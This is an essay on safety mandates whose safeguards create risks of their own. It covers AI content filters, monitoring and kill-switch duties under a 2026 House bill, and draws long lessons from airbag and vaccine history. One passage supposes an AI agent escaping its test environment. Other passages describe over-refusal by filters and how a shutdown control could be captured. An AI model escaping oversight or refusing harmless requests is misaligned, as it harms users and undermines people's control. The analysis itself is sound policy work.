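# Compulsory AI safeguards that carry risks of their own

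## What does it mean for a required safety measure to carry its own risk?

Laws sometimes require a safety measure that protects most of the people it reaches but injures a few of them. Frontal airbags, compulsory in new American cars since the late 1990s, are one example. In a hard frontal crash, the bag inflates between the driver and the steering wheel and may save a belted adult who would otherwise have died. *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that airbags had saved 9,128 belted drivers by the start of that year. In July 1995, an airbag killed a 20-day-old girl in Pennsylvania, in a car travelling at about 23 miles per hour. She was in a rear-facing child seat in the front of the car, and when the bag inflated, the cover of its compartment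 hit the back of the seat where her head was. *Air-Bag Associated Fatal Injuries to Infants and Children*, a 1995 bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that the car's sun visor and the child seat both carried labels warning against that position.

The danger that a safety measure exists to reduce is its target risk. A danger that the measure itself creates or increases is a countervailing risk. For the airbag, the target risk is death in a collision and the countervailing risk is death caused by the airbag. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collected case studies of American health and environmental policies that had created new dangers. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compared such dangers to iatrogenic injuries, which are injuries caused by medical care. Wiener still thought it almost certain that three decades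 of American risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he conceded that the data to test this were thin. He also warned that some of the trade-offs people cite are exaggerated.

A countervailing risk is also different from a cost. Wiener's test is to imagine that the measure is free. If vaccines were free and plentiful, vaccination would still make a few people ill. An assessment of a safety system should count both the cost of running it and the harm it does to people, but separately.

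The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, and a mandate is a legal duty to adopt a measure, which binds both those who would have adopted it anyway and those who would have refused. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a mandate. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Critics writing as "lawyers and technologists" replied in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the switch would not fix the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure.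 Both sides could be right, because the sponsors are talking about the target risk and the critics mostly about the countervailing risk.

### Five ways of doing harm

A safety measure can hurt someone while working exactly as designed. The Pennsylvania airbag did, and so does a vaccine that gives a small number of people a bad reaction.

It can act when there is no danger, which is a false activation: an emergency system halts a refinery because a sensor has failed.

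A required safety measure can carry its own risk because an attacker can take control of it. Whitwam writes in *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* that a kill switch built into AI chips would give hackers "a juicy target".

A required safety measure can carry its own risk by changing how people behave. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a company may release a model because it has unjustified confidence in a protection that will not last.

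Finally, a safety measure can shift the danger to someone else. Chasing a suspect may protect the suspect's next victim, but according to figures Wiener cites, police chases in California killed 12 bystanders in 1994.

Sorting harms this way is useful mainly because they need different remedies. A side effect calls for redesigning the measure or keeping it away from the people it hurts. Capture is a security problem. Misplaced confidence calls for candour about how well the measure works, and better engineering may make the problem worse if people trust the improved version more than they should. Shifted danger is the easiest to miss, because the agency or company in charge of the original danger may not be counting the people who now face it. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, acknowledged that many safety rules, perhaps most, work without conspicuous shifts of this kind, and added that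 nobody knew how common the exceptions were.

The risks a safety measure creates are also easy to overcount. Wiener argues that only the increase in risk counts. People sometimes object to cleaning up toxic waste sites because the work kills labourers, but the relevant risk is the danger of the cleanup job minus the danger of the job the labourer would otherwise have had. By the same reasoning, an AI outage caused by a safeguard is a countervailing harm only so far as it exceeds the outages customers would have suffered without the safeguard.

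A safeguard that does not work when the danger is real has failed on demand. This failure alone adds no new danger, because it only returns the target risk to its original level. It becomes harmful in its own right once people have relied on the safeguard, by releasing a riskier system or dropping some other precaution. There is also a trade-off between failure on demand and false activation. An operator who makes an alarm more sensitive will miss fewer real emergencies but respond to more false alarms, and no setting on a given detector avoids both.

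### Inherent risk and defect

Most of these harms can happen even when nothing is broken. A manufacturing defect makes a particular unit or batch depart from its design, such as an airbag inflator with a bad charge of propellant that bursts and throws metal into the cabin. Replacing the faulty parts removes the danger. An inherent risk is present in every correctly made unit. The test for telling them apart is whether a flawless unit would have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

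In the Pennsylvania crash, the harm very likely would have occurred even if the airbag worked as designed. NHTSA crash investigators recorded that the belts were in use and the baby was properly secured in her seat. The CDC advised never putting a rear-facing seat in front of any passenger airbag, so the danger was not limited to a defective batch.

The nearest thing to a measurement of how much harm from protective measures is inherent comes from medicine. Wiener reports a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to an injury from the care itself, and that 72.3% of those injuries involved no error by a physician. Wiener puts much of the blame on hospital departments that fail to pass information to one another, and a better-run hospital could prevent some of that, so 72.3% is not the inherent share. Still, a search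 for careless doctors would have explained less than a third of the injuries.

Inherent risks are harder to distinguish from defects in software. A filter that screens requests to an AI model is often itself a statistical model that scores each text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Every correctly installed copy will block some harmless texts, which is an inherent risk. If an engineer installs last month's threshold by accident and the filter starts blocking recipes, that is a defect, and the engineer may be able to fix it in an hour. Capture by an attacker has elements of both. The attacker may get in through a coding error that a patch removes, but the patched system still has the control that made it worth attacking.

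A better design can reduce even an inherent risk. Wiener's example was a "smart" airbag that would save more adults and kill fewer children than the existing kind. A designer who passes up a safer alternative may well be at fault even if every unit was made without defects.

### The three AI safeguards

The path of a request shows where the AI safeguards sit. A person types something into an app, which sends the text over the internet to servers run by the model's developer or a cloud company. There the model, a very large program running on specialised chips in a data centre, computes a response, a step engineers call inference. The response then goes back to the user. If the model is working as an agent, it also takes actions such as running commands, sending email or buying things.

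A content filter checks requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it blocks, changes or redirects what it classes as harmful. Ziosi and colleagues call this layer a guardrail and say it can go wrong by letting harmful behaviour through or by constraining legitimate use. When a filter or a model refuses a harmless request, this is usually called over-refusal.

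Monitoring runs alongside the traffic and can reach further into the system. Depending on the system, it may cover user accounts, inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, activity inside the model, or the behaviour of the chips. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring mainly detects and reports problems, and does little to reduce risk directly. Its value depends on whether someone then acts, for example by reviewing the case, restricting an account, or rolling the system back to an earlier state. If nobody reads the alerts, monitoring still collects a great deal of information about users without protecting anyone.

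A shutdown capability, popularly called a kill switch, is the technical means to slow, suspend or stop an AI system quickly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins with the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. It then shows that an AI system has many places to intervene instead of a single switch, from the hardware up through the network to the software. At every level, the action can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

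Ways to shut down an AI system range from narrow software controls to cutting the electricity supply. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, so that withholding authorisation would cut off the computing power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

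The right level of intervention depends on the emergency. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that customer. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing, companies may have to coordinate several broad measures at once to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader interventions may do more collateral damage, and that whoever holds the control at a given level may be neither the model's developer nor its owner. Someone therefore has to identify the source of the problem, the least disruptive way to stop it, and whom to contact.

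The safeguards also interact. An operator can set a monitor's alert to suspend an account or stop a model automatically. This saves time in a real emergency, but a false alarm will also suspend the account or stop the model.

### What a law can compel, and who bears the risk

A legislature can mandate these safeguards in different ways. It can require a capability, such as a means of stopping a system, whether or not anyone uses it. It can require that the capability be used on command. It can set a performance standard, which specifies the result, or a design standard, which specifies how to achieve it. It can also require a company to keep and hand over records.

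The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, combines three of these. Developers would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a developer to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The record-keeping duties include reporting an incident within 15 days of learning of it and, after a shutdown order, preserving the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the automatic logs of what it did).

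American car rules illustrate the difference between performance and design requirements. From 1984 the federal standard called for automatic protection of front-seat occupants, and carmakers could meet it with airbags or with seat belts that fastened themselves. In 1991, as NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* recounts, Congress passed a law requiring airbags specifically, so manufacturers had to install them even if they had a better way to protect occupants.

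Each kind of duty carries its own risk. An attacker may find a shutdown capability even if it is never used. A power to give orders creates the risk of a mistaken or excessive order, even when the machinery works perfectly. A design standard can put the same weakness into every product. A performance standard protects only against what its test measures, and a duty to keep records creates records that can leak. Someone who objects to "a kill switch mandate" may have any one of these risks in mind, and an answer about a different risk will not satisfy them.

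Safeguards also differ in who bears their risks. With compulsory vaccination, the person the law compels, or that person's child, bears the risk of a reaction. With airbags, the law bound carmakers, but infants in the front seat bore the danger. With AI, the risk usually spreads further beyond those the law binds. The House bill would initially cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. If one of those systems stops, the loss spreads to everyone who built something on it. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) told businesses that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that they needed to plan for one.

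An event in June 2026 had already shown how much the two groups can differ, although it involved no kill switch law. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The order bound only Anthropic, but Americans also lost access to the models, even though the order did not concern them.

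People who bear a risk but take no part in the decision tend to have less say in how large the risk becomes. The Harvard hospital study found more injuries from care among older patients, the uninsured and patients at hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods. Wiener remarks that these groups may have less effective voices in the system. The House bill includes some provisions for bystanders. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require a means of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. After a shutdown order, the developer would have to notify users as far as practicable. But the bill gives only the developer, not a hospital or bank that depends on the model, a right to petition for reconsideration or seek review in a federal appeals court.

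## What did the airbag mandate show?

In the 1990s, airbags killed children who had no say in the rule that required the bags, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. The standard sets out how cars sold in the United States must protect their occupants in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated each death, changed the rule, and measured the effect. Few mandates have produced such good evidence of how a safety rule can add danger and how much of that danger a correction can remove.

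### Why the first few inches are dangerous

When a car hits a wall at 30 mph, the front bumper stops at once, but the cabin keeps moving at nearly full speed for about 50 milliseconds, and the people inside stay in their seats. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin stops too, and anyone without a belt flies forward into the steering wheel or dashboard. The airbag has to be full before that happens. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), a study for NHTSA, describes how sensors detect the sudden deceleration and a control unit fires a propellant. This produces gas that pushes the bag out through a cover in the steering wheel or instrument panel and fills it, all in less than 50 milliseconds. The occupant then sinks into the bag and pushes the gas out through vents, which absorbs the energy gradually.

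To fill a bag that fast, the gas must start at a much higher pressure than it will have in the full bag. The bag cushions someone sitting well back, but anyone touching the cover, or within two or three inches of it, takes the force of the bag as it bursts out. A baby in a rear-facing seat is that close all the time. Hard braking can pull other occupants forward with a force equal to their body weight, and small children cannot brace themselves against it. Short drivers often sit close to the wheel to reach the pedals, and anyone may lean forward to adjust the radio.

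### How the test favoured forceful bags

To certify a car with first-generation airbags, a carmaker had to show that it passed two 30 mph crash tests into a rigid barrier, one with belted dummies in the front seats and one with unbelted dummies. The unbelted dummy had the build of an average man. Testing with unbelted dummies made sense in the early 1980s, because fewer than 15% of Americans wore belts. But to stop an unbelted man on its own, a bag had to fill with a lot of gas very quickly. Bags in small cars had to fill even sooner, because small cars stop more abruptly. The test included no dummies the size of a child or a small woman, so a bag could pass and still endanger both.

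By 1996 belt use had reached 61%, but the test still required the same protection for an unbelted man. An engineer from Ford had told NHTSA the year before that gentler bags would find the unbelted test very difficult or impossible to pass. Ford had an interest in an easier test, and there is evidence that the rule was only part of the problem. Kahane found that some manufacturers had weakened their bags in 1996 or 1997 while still certifying their cars by the barrier crash. Even before the test changed, driver bags in cars from the 1995 model year onwards were killing people at about half the rate of older ones, probably because manufacturers had added internal straps and shortened the bags' reach. Carmakers could therefore reduce the danger somewhat under the old rule, though it is unclear by how much. NHTSA reserved judgment on whether they could eventually have weakened the bags across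 the fleet without a new test.

Nor did the law strictly require most of these early bags, since manufacturers could still choose automatic belts until the 1991 Act took effect for cars built after September 1, 1997. (Whether that choice protected carmakers from lawsuits was the issue in *Geier v. American Honda*.)

### Deaths and lives saved

By January 1, 2009, NHTSA had confirmed 296 deaths from frontal airbags: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. It estimated that the airbags had saved 28,244 lives, or about 95 for each confirmed death.

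Investigators established the deaths case by case, using medical records and evidence from inside the car, and counted only crashes that the victim would otherwise have survived. The number of lives saved is a statistical estimate, and it would miss any tendency of drivers to take more risks because they had an airbag. Neither figure covers injuries that people survived. A chapter on the website Science Serving Society, using figures from 2003, accepts that airbags reduce drivers' risk of death in a crash but says their net effect on injuries of different severities was still uncertain.

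For children the balance was far worse than 95 to one. Kahane counted 351 children aged 12 or under who died in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003 in seats with first-generation airbags. Airbags killed 146 children in otherwise survivable crashes, equal to about 42% of that count. (The two counts come from separate databases that do not match perfectly.) For drivers, the corresponding figures were 29,361 deaths in frontal crashes and 78 deaths caused by the airbag, or well under 1%. An earlier NHTSA analysis had found that airbags significantly increased the overall risk of death for children up to about the age of ten.

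Seat position also matters. NHTSA's November 1996 analysis *The Safety Problem* credited passenger bags with saving 164 people by then and blamed them for killing 32, all but one of them children. It projected that if every car and light truck had the bags then on sale, and nobody changed their behaviour, passenger bags would save 714 teenagers and adults a year and kill 128 children.

Many of the children who died had not been properly restrained, so the airbags were not the only cause. The extra force meant to protect unbelted adults was part of what made the bags so dangerous to a child who had slid forward, but about 60% of the people in NHTSA's 2009 estimate of lives saved had not been wearing a belt.

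### Warnings, switches and a new test

NHTSA knew about the danger to infants early. It warned parents in 1991 never to put a rear-facing seat in front of an airbag, and it required warning labels in vehicles built after August 1994. It was slower to see the danger to older children. Laboratory work in the 1970s had shown that an airbag could hurt a child standing close to it, but NHTSA concluded in a 1980 report that on balance airbags would protect small children well. It still said much the same about most children in a May 1995 press release.

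In October 1995 NHTSA began urging parents to put all children in the back seat, and carmakers, insurers and safety groups soon joined the campaign. According to NHTSA, 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought it safe for children aged eight or under to ride in front of a passenger airbag. By 2002 only 18% did. Crash records from three states show that behaviour changed too. The share of children under four riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, but the share among those aged 8 to 12 fell only from 39% to 35%.

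Child deaths from airbags kept rising for a while because more cars on the road had passenger airbags. NHTSA counted 8 deaths in 1995, 25 in 1996, 32 in 1998 and 9 in 2000. The campaign mattered because a new airbag design could not make cars already sold any safer.

On-off switches worked less well. From June 1995 NHTSA let carmakers fit them in vehicles without a back seat that could take a child seat, mostly pickup trucks. A survey in 2000 found that drivers had switched the airbag off for 74% of passengers aged one to six but only 30% of those aged 11 and 12. They had also switched it off for 56% of passengers aged 70 or over, most of whom would have been safer with it on. From January 1998 people at high risk could have a switch added to any car at their own expense. By August 2002 only 12,513 vehicles were known to have had one added.

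The redesign depended on a change to the test. On March 19, 1997, after a petition from the carmakers' trade association, NHTSA gave manufacturers an alternative to the unbelted barrier crash. They could mount the car's interior on a sled and slow it from 30 mph over 125 milliseconds, which was gentler than a barrier crash in a typical 1990s car. This let them remove some of the propellant. About 70% of new cars, by sales, used the sled test throughout the 1998 model year, and about 99% did by the start of the 1999 model year.

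NHTSA had first run 89 laboratory tests to estimate the effect of weaker airbags. It forecast that they would cut airbag deaths among children aged 1 to 12 by 44%. It expected deaths among adults sitting in the right position to rise by 0.3% to 2.8%, because some people might push through a weaker bag and hit the structure behind it.

### What Kahane found

Kahane compared cars with old and new airbags over the same calendar years, 1998 to 2003, when parents with either type had heard the same warnings. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the new bags with that of the back-seat campaign. Kahane counted the children killed by airbags in survivable crashes for every billion years of vehicle registration.

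| Period and type of bag | Child deaths | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997, first-generation | 65 | 886.7 |
| 1998–2003, first-generation | 75 | 353.0 |
| 1998–2003, certified by sled test | 15 | 61.6 |

The fall from 886.7 to 353.0, about 60%, happened in cars with the old bags, so Kahane attributes it to changes in behaviour. Kahane attributes the further 83% fall, from 353.0 to 61.6, to the redesign. The total fall was 93%.

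NHTSA's forecast of a 44% reduction in deaths was therefore much too low. For every 100 children the old bags would have killed, the agency expected the new ones to kill 56, but they killed about 17. The reduction was similar without infants, for whom NHTSA had made no forecast, at 78% for children up to five and 82% for those aged six to ten. Deaths fell this much even though carmakers reduced the bags' peak pressure by less than NHTSA had expected. Kahane suggests that other design changes, such as inflators that used stored gas, may have helped. Families with newer cars may also have been more careful about belts and seats, and the comparison would not adjust for that.

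Kahane found no significant change for adults. Drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes was the same with old and new bags, with a margin of error from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. Kahane concludes that the new bags "preserved the life-saving benefits" of the old ones. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because they cannot rule out the 0.3% to 2.8% increase that NHTSA had feared, all of which falls within that margin. Because so many more adults than children die in frontal crashes, even a small increase could mean many more deaths. NHTSA had expected the children saved to outnumber the adults lost if the increase was near the bottom of that range. That was a reasonable bet, and nothing in the crash data shows that it went wrong.

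### Advanced bags

The sled test was temporary. In May 2000 NHTSA amended the standard again to require "advanced" bags, phased in between September 2003 and September 2006. These had to either stay off when a child was in the seat or inflate gently enough to be safe, and most manufacturers fitted sensors that switch the bag off. The new tests used dummies of small women and children as well as average men. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child deaths caused by airbags in vehicles from the 2004 model year or later.

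There is less evidence that advanced bags saved more lives overall than the sled-tested bags they replaced. *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* (Greenwell, 2013) compared death rates in the same models before and after the change. With advanced bags, the risk of death was 4% lower for drivers and 2% higher for front passengers, but neither difference was statistically significant. *How Have Changes in Front Air Bag Designs Affected Frontal Crash Death Rates?* (2014) compared advanced bags with sled-tested bags that already had some of the newer features. It found a significant increase in deaths among belted drivers and a similar but non-significant reduction among unbelted drivers. Correcting a safeguard can also have side effects, and this correction was much harder to evaluate than the first because so few deaths caused by airbags remained to prevent.

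### A different problem: Takata

Airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, killed people by bursting and throwing metal fragments into the cabin. Their propellant, ammonium nitrate, could deteriorate over years of heat and humidity and then burn too violently for the metal housing to contain. By September 2024, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States (Claims Journal, 2024), where carmakers had recalled about 67 million inflators. BTW Media (2026) gives the same US death toll as of July 2026, along with at least 400 alleged injuries.

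The Takata fault was much larger than one bad batch, because the weakness came from the choice of propellant. But it was still a defect, so adding the Takata deaths to NHTSA's count of 296 would overstate the inherent risk of airbags.

### The cost of waiting

Although airbags caused deaths that a safer design might have prevented, NHTSA had already waited a long time before the mandate took effect. The government first proposed automatic protection in 1969 and by 1972 had decided to require it for cars built after August 1975. In the meantime, most carmakers chose another option the rule allowed, a device that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants buckled their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned any such requirement in 1974. The Transportation Secretary suspended the airbag-or-automatic-belt rule in 1976, expecting public resistance. A successor revived it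 in 1977, and the next administration scrapped it in 1981, before it had applied to any model year.

NHTSA said it scrapped the rule because the industry's plans had changed. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Most of those belts would be easy to detach, and NHTSA thought many people would detach them and leave them that way. It was no longer confident that a rule costing about $1 billion would do much good.

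Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags. NHTSA had not considered this, though it still believed that airbags worked. All nine justices faulted the agency for that omission. They split five to four on whether it had also been too quick to dismiss the detachable belts. The Court did not order NHTSA to require airbags, and it accepted that an agency may drop a safety rule because of serious uncertainty about its benefits. But the agency has to explain its decision from the evidence, just as it would when adopting a rule. NHTSA issued a new version of the standard in 1984.

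The number of deaths the delay caused depends on how many lives airbags are estimated to save. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that airbags and automatic belts together could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it lowered the figure to 9,000. Both now look too high for airbags alone. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017. Much of the gap exists because far more people now wear ordinary belts, which saved an estimated 14,955 lives that year. But Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, found that the government's 1984 forecast had also overestimated how well airbags worked, though they still judged airbags a reasonable investment in safety.

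Even by the lower estimates, delaying the mandate led to many deaths. In 1996 NHTSA estimated that a fleet fully equipped with the airbags of the day would save about 3,000 teenagers and adults a year and, if nothing else changed, kill 128 children a year. Each year of delay put roughly one more model year of cars without airbags on the road. Over the life of those cars, airbags would have saved about as many people as a fully equipped fleet saves in one year. An earlier mandate would also have killed more children, because it would have put forceful airbags in front of them before anyone had told parents to use the back seat. But carmakers used existing technology for the 1997 redesign, and the main changes reached new cars within about two years of the new test. A requirement in the 1970s or 1980s that included a child dummy in the test might have prevented many of the deaths from delay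 and many of those caused by airbags.

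## What did vaccination programmes show about rare harms?

Vaccine injuries are harder to recognise than child deaths from airbags, where investigators could usually establish the cause from the injuries and the wreck. Most of the illnesses that vaccines occasionally cause also occur in people who have had no vaccine, so a doctor often cannot tell from a single patient whether a vaccine was responsible. Some of these illnesses are also too rare a side effect to show up clearly in a trial, and health agencies found them only once the vaccine was in general use.

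### Recommended, required or offered in a campaign

People often use "mandate" for three different arrangements. A recommendation is advice. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has traditionally voted on who should have which vaccines, and the director of the CDC decides whether to adopt its advice. A requirement is a legal duty, usually a state law under which children need certain vaccines to attend school. A mass campaign is an effort to vaccinate large numbers of people quickly, and they may be free to refuse.

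People received the Cutter polio vaccine of 1955 and the swine flu vaccine of 1976 through voluntary mass campaigns. The first rotavirus vaccine was recommended. Oral polio vaccine came closest to a mandate, because ACIP recommended it for routine use and state school-entry laws generally required vaccination against polio. Those laws usually did not specify which polio vaccine, so most doctors gave the one ACIP recommended.

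### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

The first licensed polio vaccine used virus that the manufacturer was supposed to have killed, but in April 1955 some lots from Cutter Laboratories still contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* puts the number of contaminated doses at about 120,000, most of them given to schoolchildren. The children then exposed about 100,000 people at home. The outbreak left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10.

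Here the cause was fairly easy to see. Paralysis typically began in the arm that had received the injection, and Idaho, which usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June, had 88. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, lists among the causes an inactivation process that the manufacturers did not fully understand. This was a defect, like the one in Takata's inflators, since a properly made dose of the same vaccine cannot cause polio. (The lawsuits that followed still influence who pays for vaccine injuries.)

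### Swine flu, 1976

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the population against a swine flu virus that it feared would cause a pandemic. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the virus showed no sign of spreading. But doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among the recipients. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, and about 20% still cannot walk after six months.

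The reports alone could not show that the vaccine was responsible. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the syndrome affects between 0.81 and 1.89 people in every 100,000 each year. At those rates, 40 million people would have roughly 40 to 90 cases in any six weeks, even without a vaccine. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes how epidemiologists had to determine whether there were more cases than expected, and whether any excess arose only because doctors were looking harder. The consensus was that the excess was real. The usual estimate is that vaccination multiplied the risk by 7.6, which meant about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, or some 400 in all.

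The government stopped the campaign. Had the flu been spreading, the same ten cases per million would have been a small harm compared with what the vaccine prevented. Flu can itself set off Guillain-Barré syndrome, and *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination* found that in a typical flu season, with more than 5% of people infected and a vaccine at least 60% effective, vaccination lowers a person's overall risk of the syndrome. In 1976 the flu did not spread, so vaccination added a risk without that benefit, but officials had to order the vaccine before they could know this.

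### Oral polio vaccine

Before there were vaccines, wild poliovirus paralysed between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 of the people it infected, depending on the type of virus, according to *A Health Economic Analysis for Oral Poliovirus Vaccine to Prevent COVID‐19*. The oral vaccine, which children swallow as drops, contains live, weakened poliovirus that multiplies in the gut and produces strong immunity there. The vaccine is cheap and needs no needle. Very occasionally, though, the weakened virus mutates in the gut, regains its ability to attack the nervous system, and paralyses the child or a close contact. Every dose carries this risk, even when it is made correctly.

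The CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* (ACIP recommendations, 2000) puts the risk of paralysis from the oral polio vaccine at one case for every 2.4 million doses. The risk is highest for the first dose, at one case per 750,000. From 1980 the vaccine paralysed an average of eight or nine Americans a year.

The polio vaccine caused very few cases of paralysis compared with the epidemics it prevented. But no one has caught paralytic polio from wild virus circulating in the United States since 1979. The vaccine caused 59 of the 61 cases of paralytic polio recorded there between 1990 and 1999, according to *Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States*. The vaccine was no more dangerous than before, but vaccination had removed the disease that made its small risk worth taking.

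Whether the vaccine lowers a child's risk of paralysis depends on how likely the child is to catch wild polio. For a rough calculation, let p be an unvaccinated child's chance of catching it and q the chance that an infection causes paralysis. Without the vaccine, the child's risk of paralysis is p × q. With a vaccine that works perfectly, the only risk is from the vaccine itself, about 1 in 750,000 for the first dose. If q is 1 in 200, the two risks are equal when p is 1 in 3,750. If q is 1 in 2,000, they are equal when p is 1 in 375. In the epidemic years p was far above both figures, but by the 1990s it was far below them.

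But p was low only because almost all other children had been vaccinated. If parents had acted on the calculation and refused all polio vaccines, an imported case could have started a new epidemic. The sensible response was to switch to inactivated vaccine, which was available in the United States. This is the injected, killed-virus kind that Cutter had failed to make properly. When made correctly, it protects the child from paralysis and cannot cause it.

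ACIP nevertheless kept the oral vaccine as the routine choice until 1997, partly because travellers could still bring wild virus into the country. The vaccine virus also spread from vaccinated children to others and immunised some people whom the programme had missed, which ACIP counted as a benefit. And some experts feared that parents and doctors would balk at extra injections, so that fewer children would complete the course. These were serious arguments, but during the delay the vaccine paralysed eight or nine people a year, or roughly 140 to 150 between 1980 and 1996.

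The change came in two steps. In 1997 ACIP recommended two injections followed by two oral doses. The CDC's *Paralytic Poliomyelitis* explains that progress against polio abroad had by then reduced the risk of importing it. The CDC had expected 30 to 40 vaccine-caused cases between 1997 and 2000 if nothing changed. There were 13, all linked to the old all-oral schedule. From January 2000 ACIP recommended injections alone, and the last American case was in 1999. States could keep their school vaccination requirements, because children could meet them with the safer vaccine.

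Japan switched to the inactivated vaccine later, in 2012. It found no wild virus in paralysed patients after 1980, but stalled trials of a Japanese inactivated vaccine delayed the switch, according to *Vaccine chronicle in Japan*. Where vaccination rates are low, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also pass from person to person long enough to become dangerous again. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* reported in 2015 that 686 people had been paralysed in this way since 2006. In the interview *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress*, the vaccine scientist says that the oral vaccine now causes more paralysis worldwide than wild virus does, and he wants countries to use the inactivated vaccine as widely as possible.

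### How agencies find a rare harm

American agencies found the danger of the first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in less than a year. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Before the current vaccines arrived in 2006, it put 55,000 to 70,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved RotaShield on August 31, 1998. During the trials, a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the intestine slides into another. There were too few cases to show that the vaccine caused them, but according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the package insert and the advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) both mentioned the possibility.

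The first evidence came from spontaneous reports. Since 1990, patients, families and doctors have been able to report any illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which was created in response to a 1986 law that also set up compensation for vaccine injuries. VAERS accepts every report, whether or not the vaccine caused the illness. It misses many illnesses and has no count of the people vaccinated, so it usually cannot show how common a problem is, but it can show that something needs investigating. By July 7, 1999, it held 15 reports of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, and the CDC advised doctors to postpone further doses.

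Researchers then ran a case-control study. They compared infants who had the obstruction with similar infants who did not, to see how many in each group had recently had the vaccine. The risk was more than 30 times higher three to seven days after the first dose, and overall about one vaccinated infant in 10,000 developed the obstruction, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

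Linked medical records offer a faster way to check a suspicion. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the CDC works with health care organisations whose records show who was vaccinated and who later fell ill. Researchers can then calculate rates of illness instead of just counting reports. They still have to compare the groups carefully, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in health, income and how often they see a doctor.

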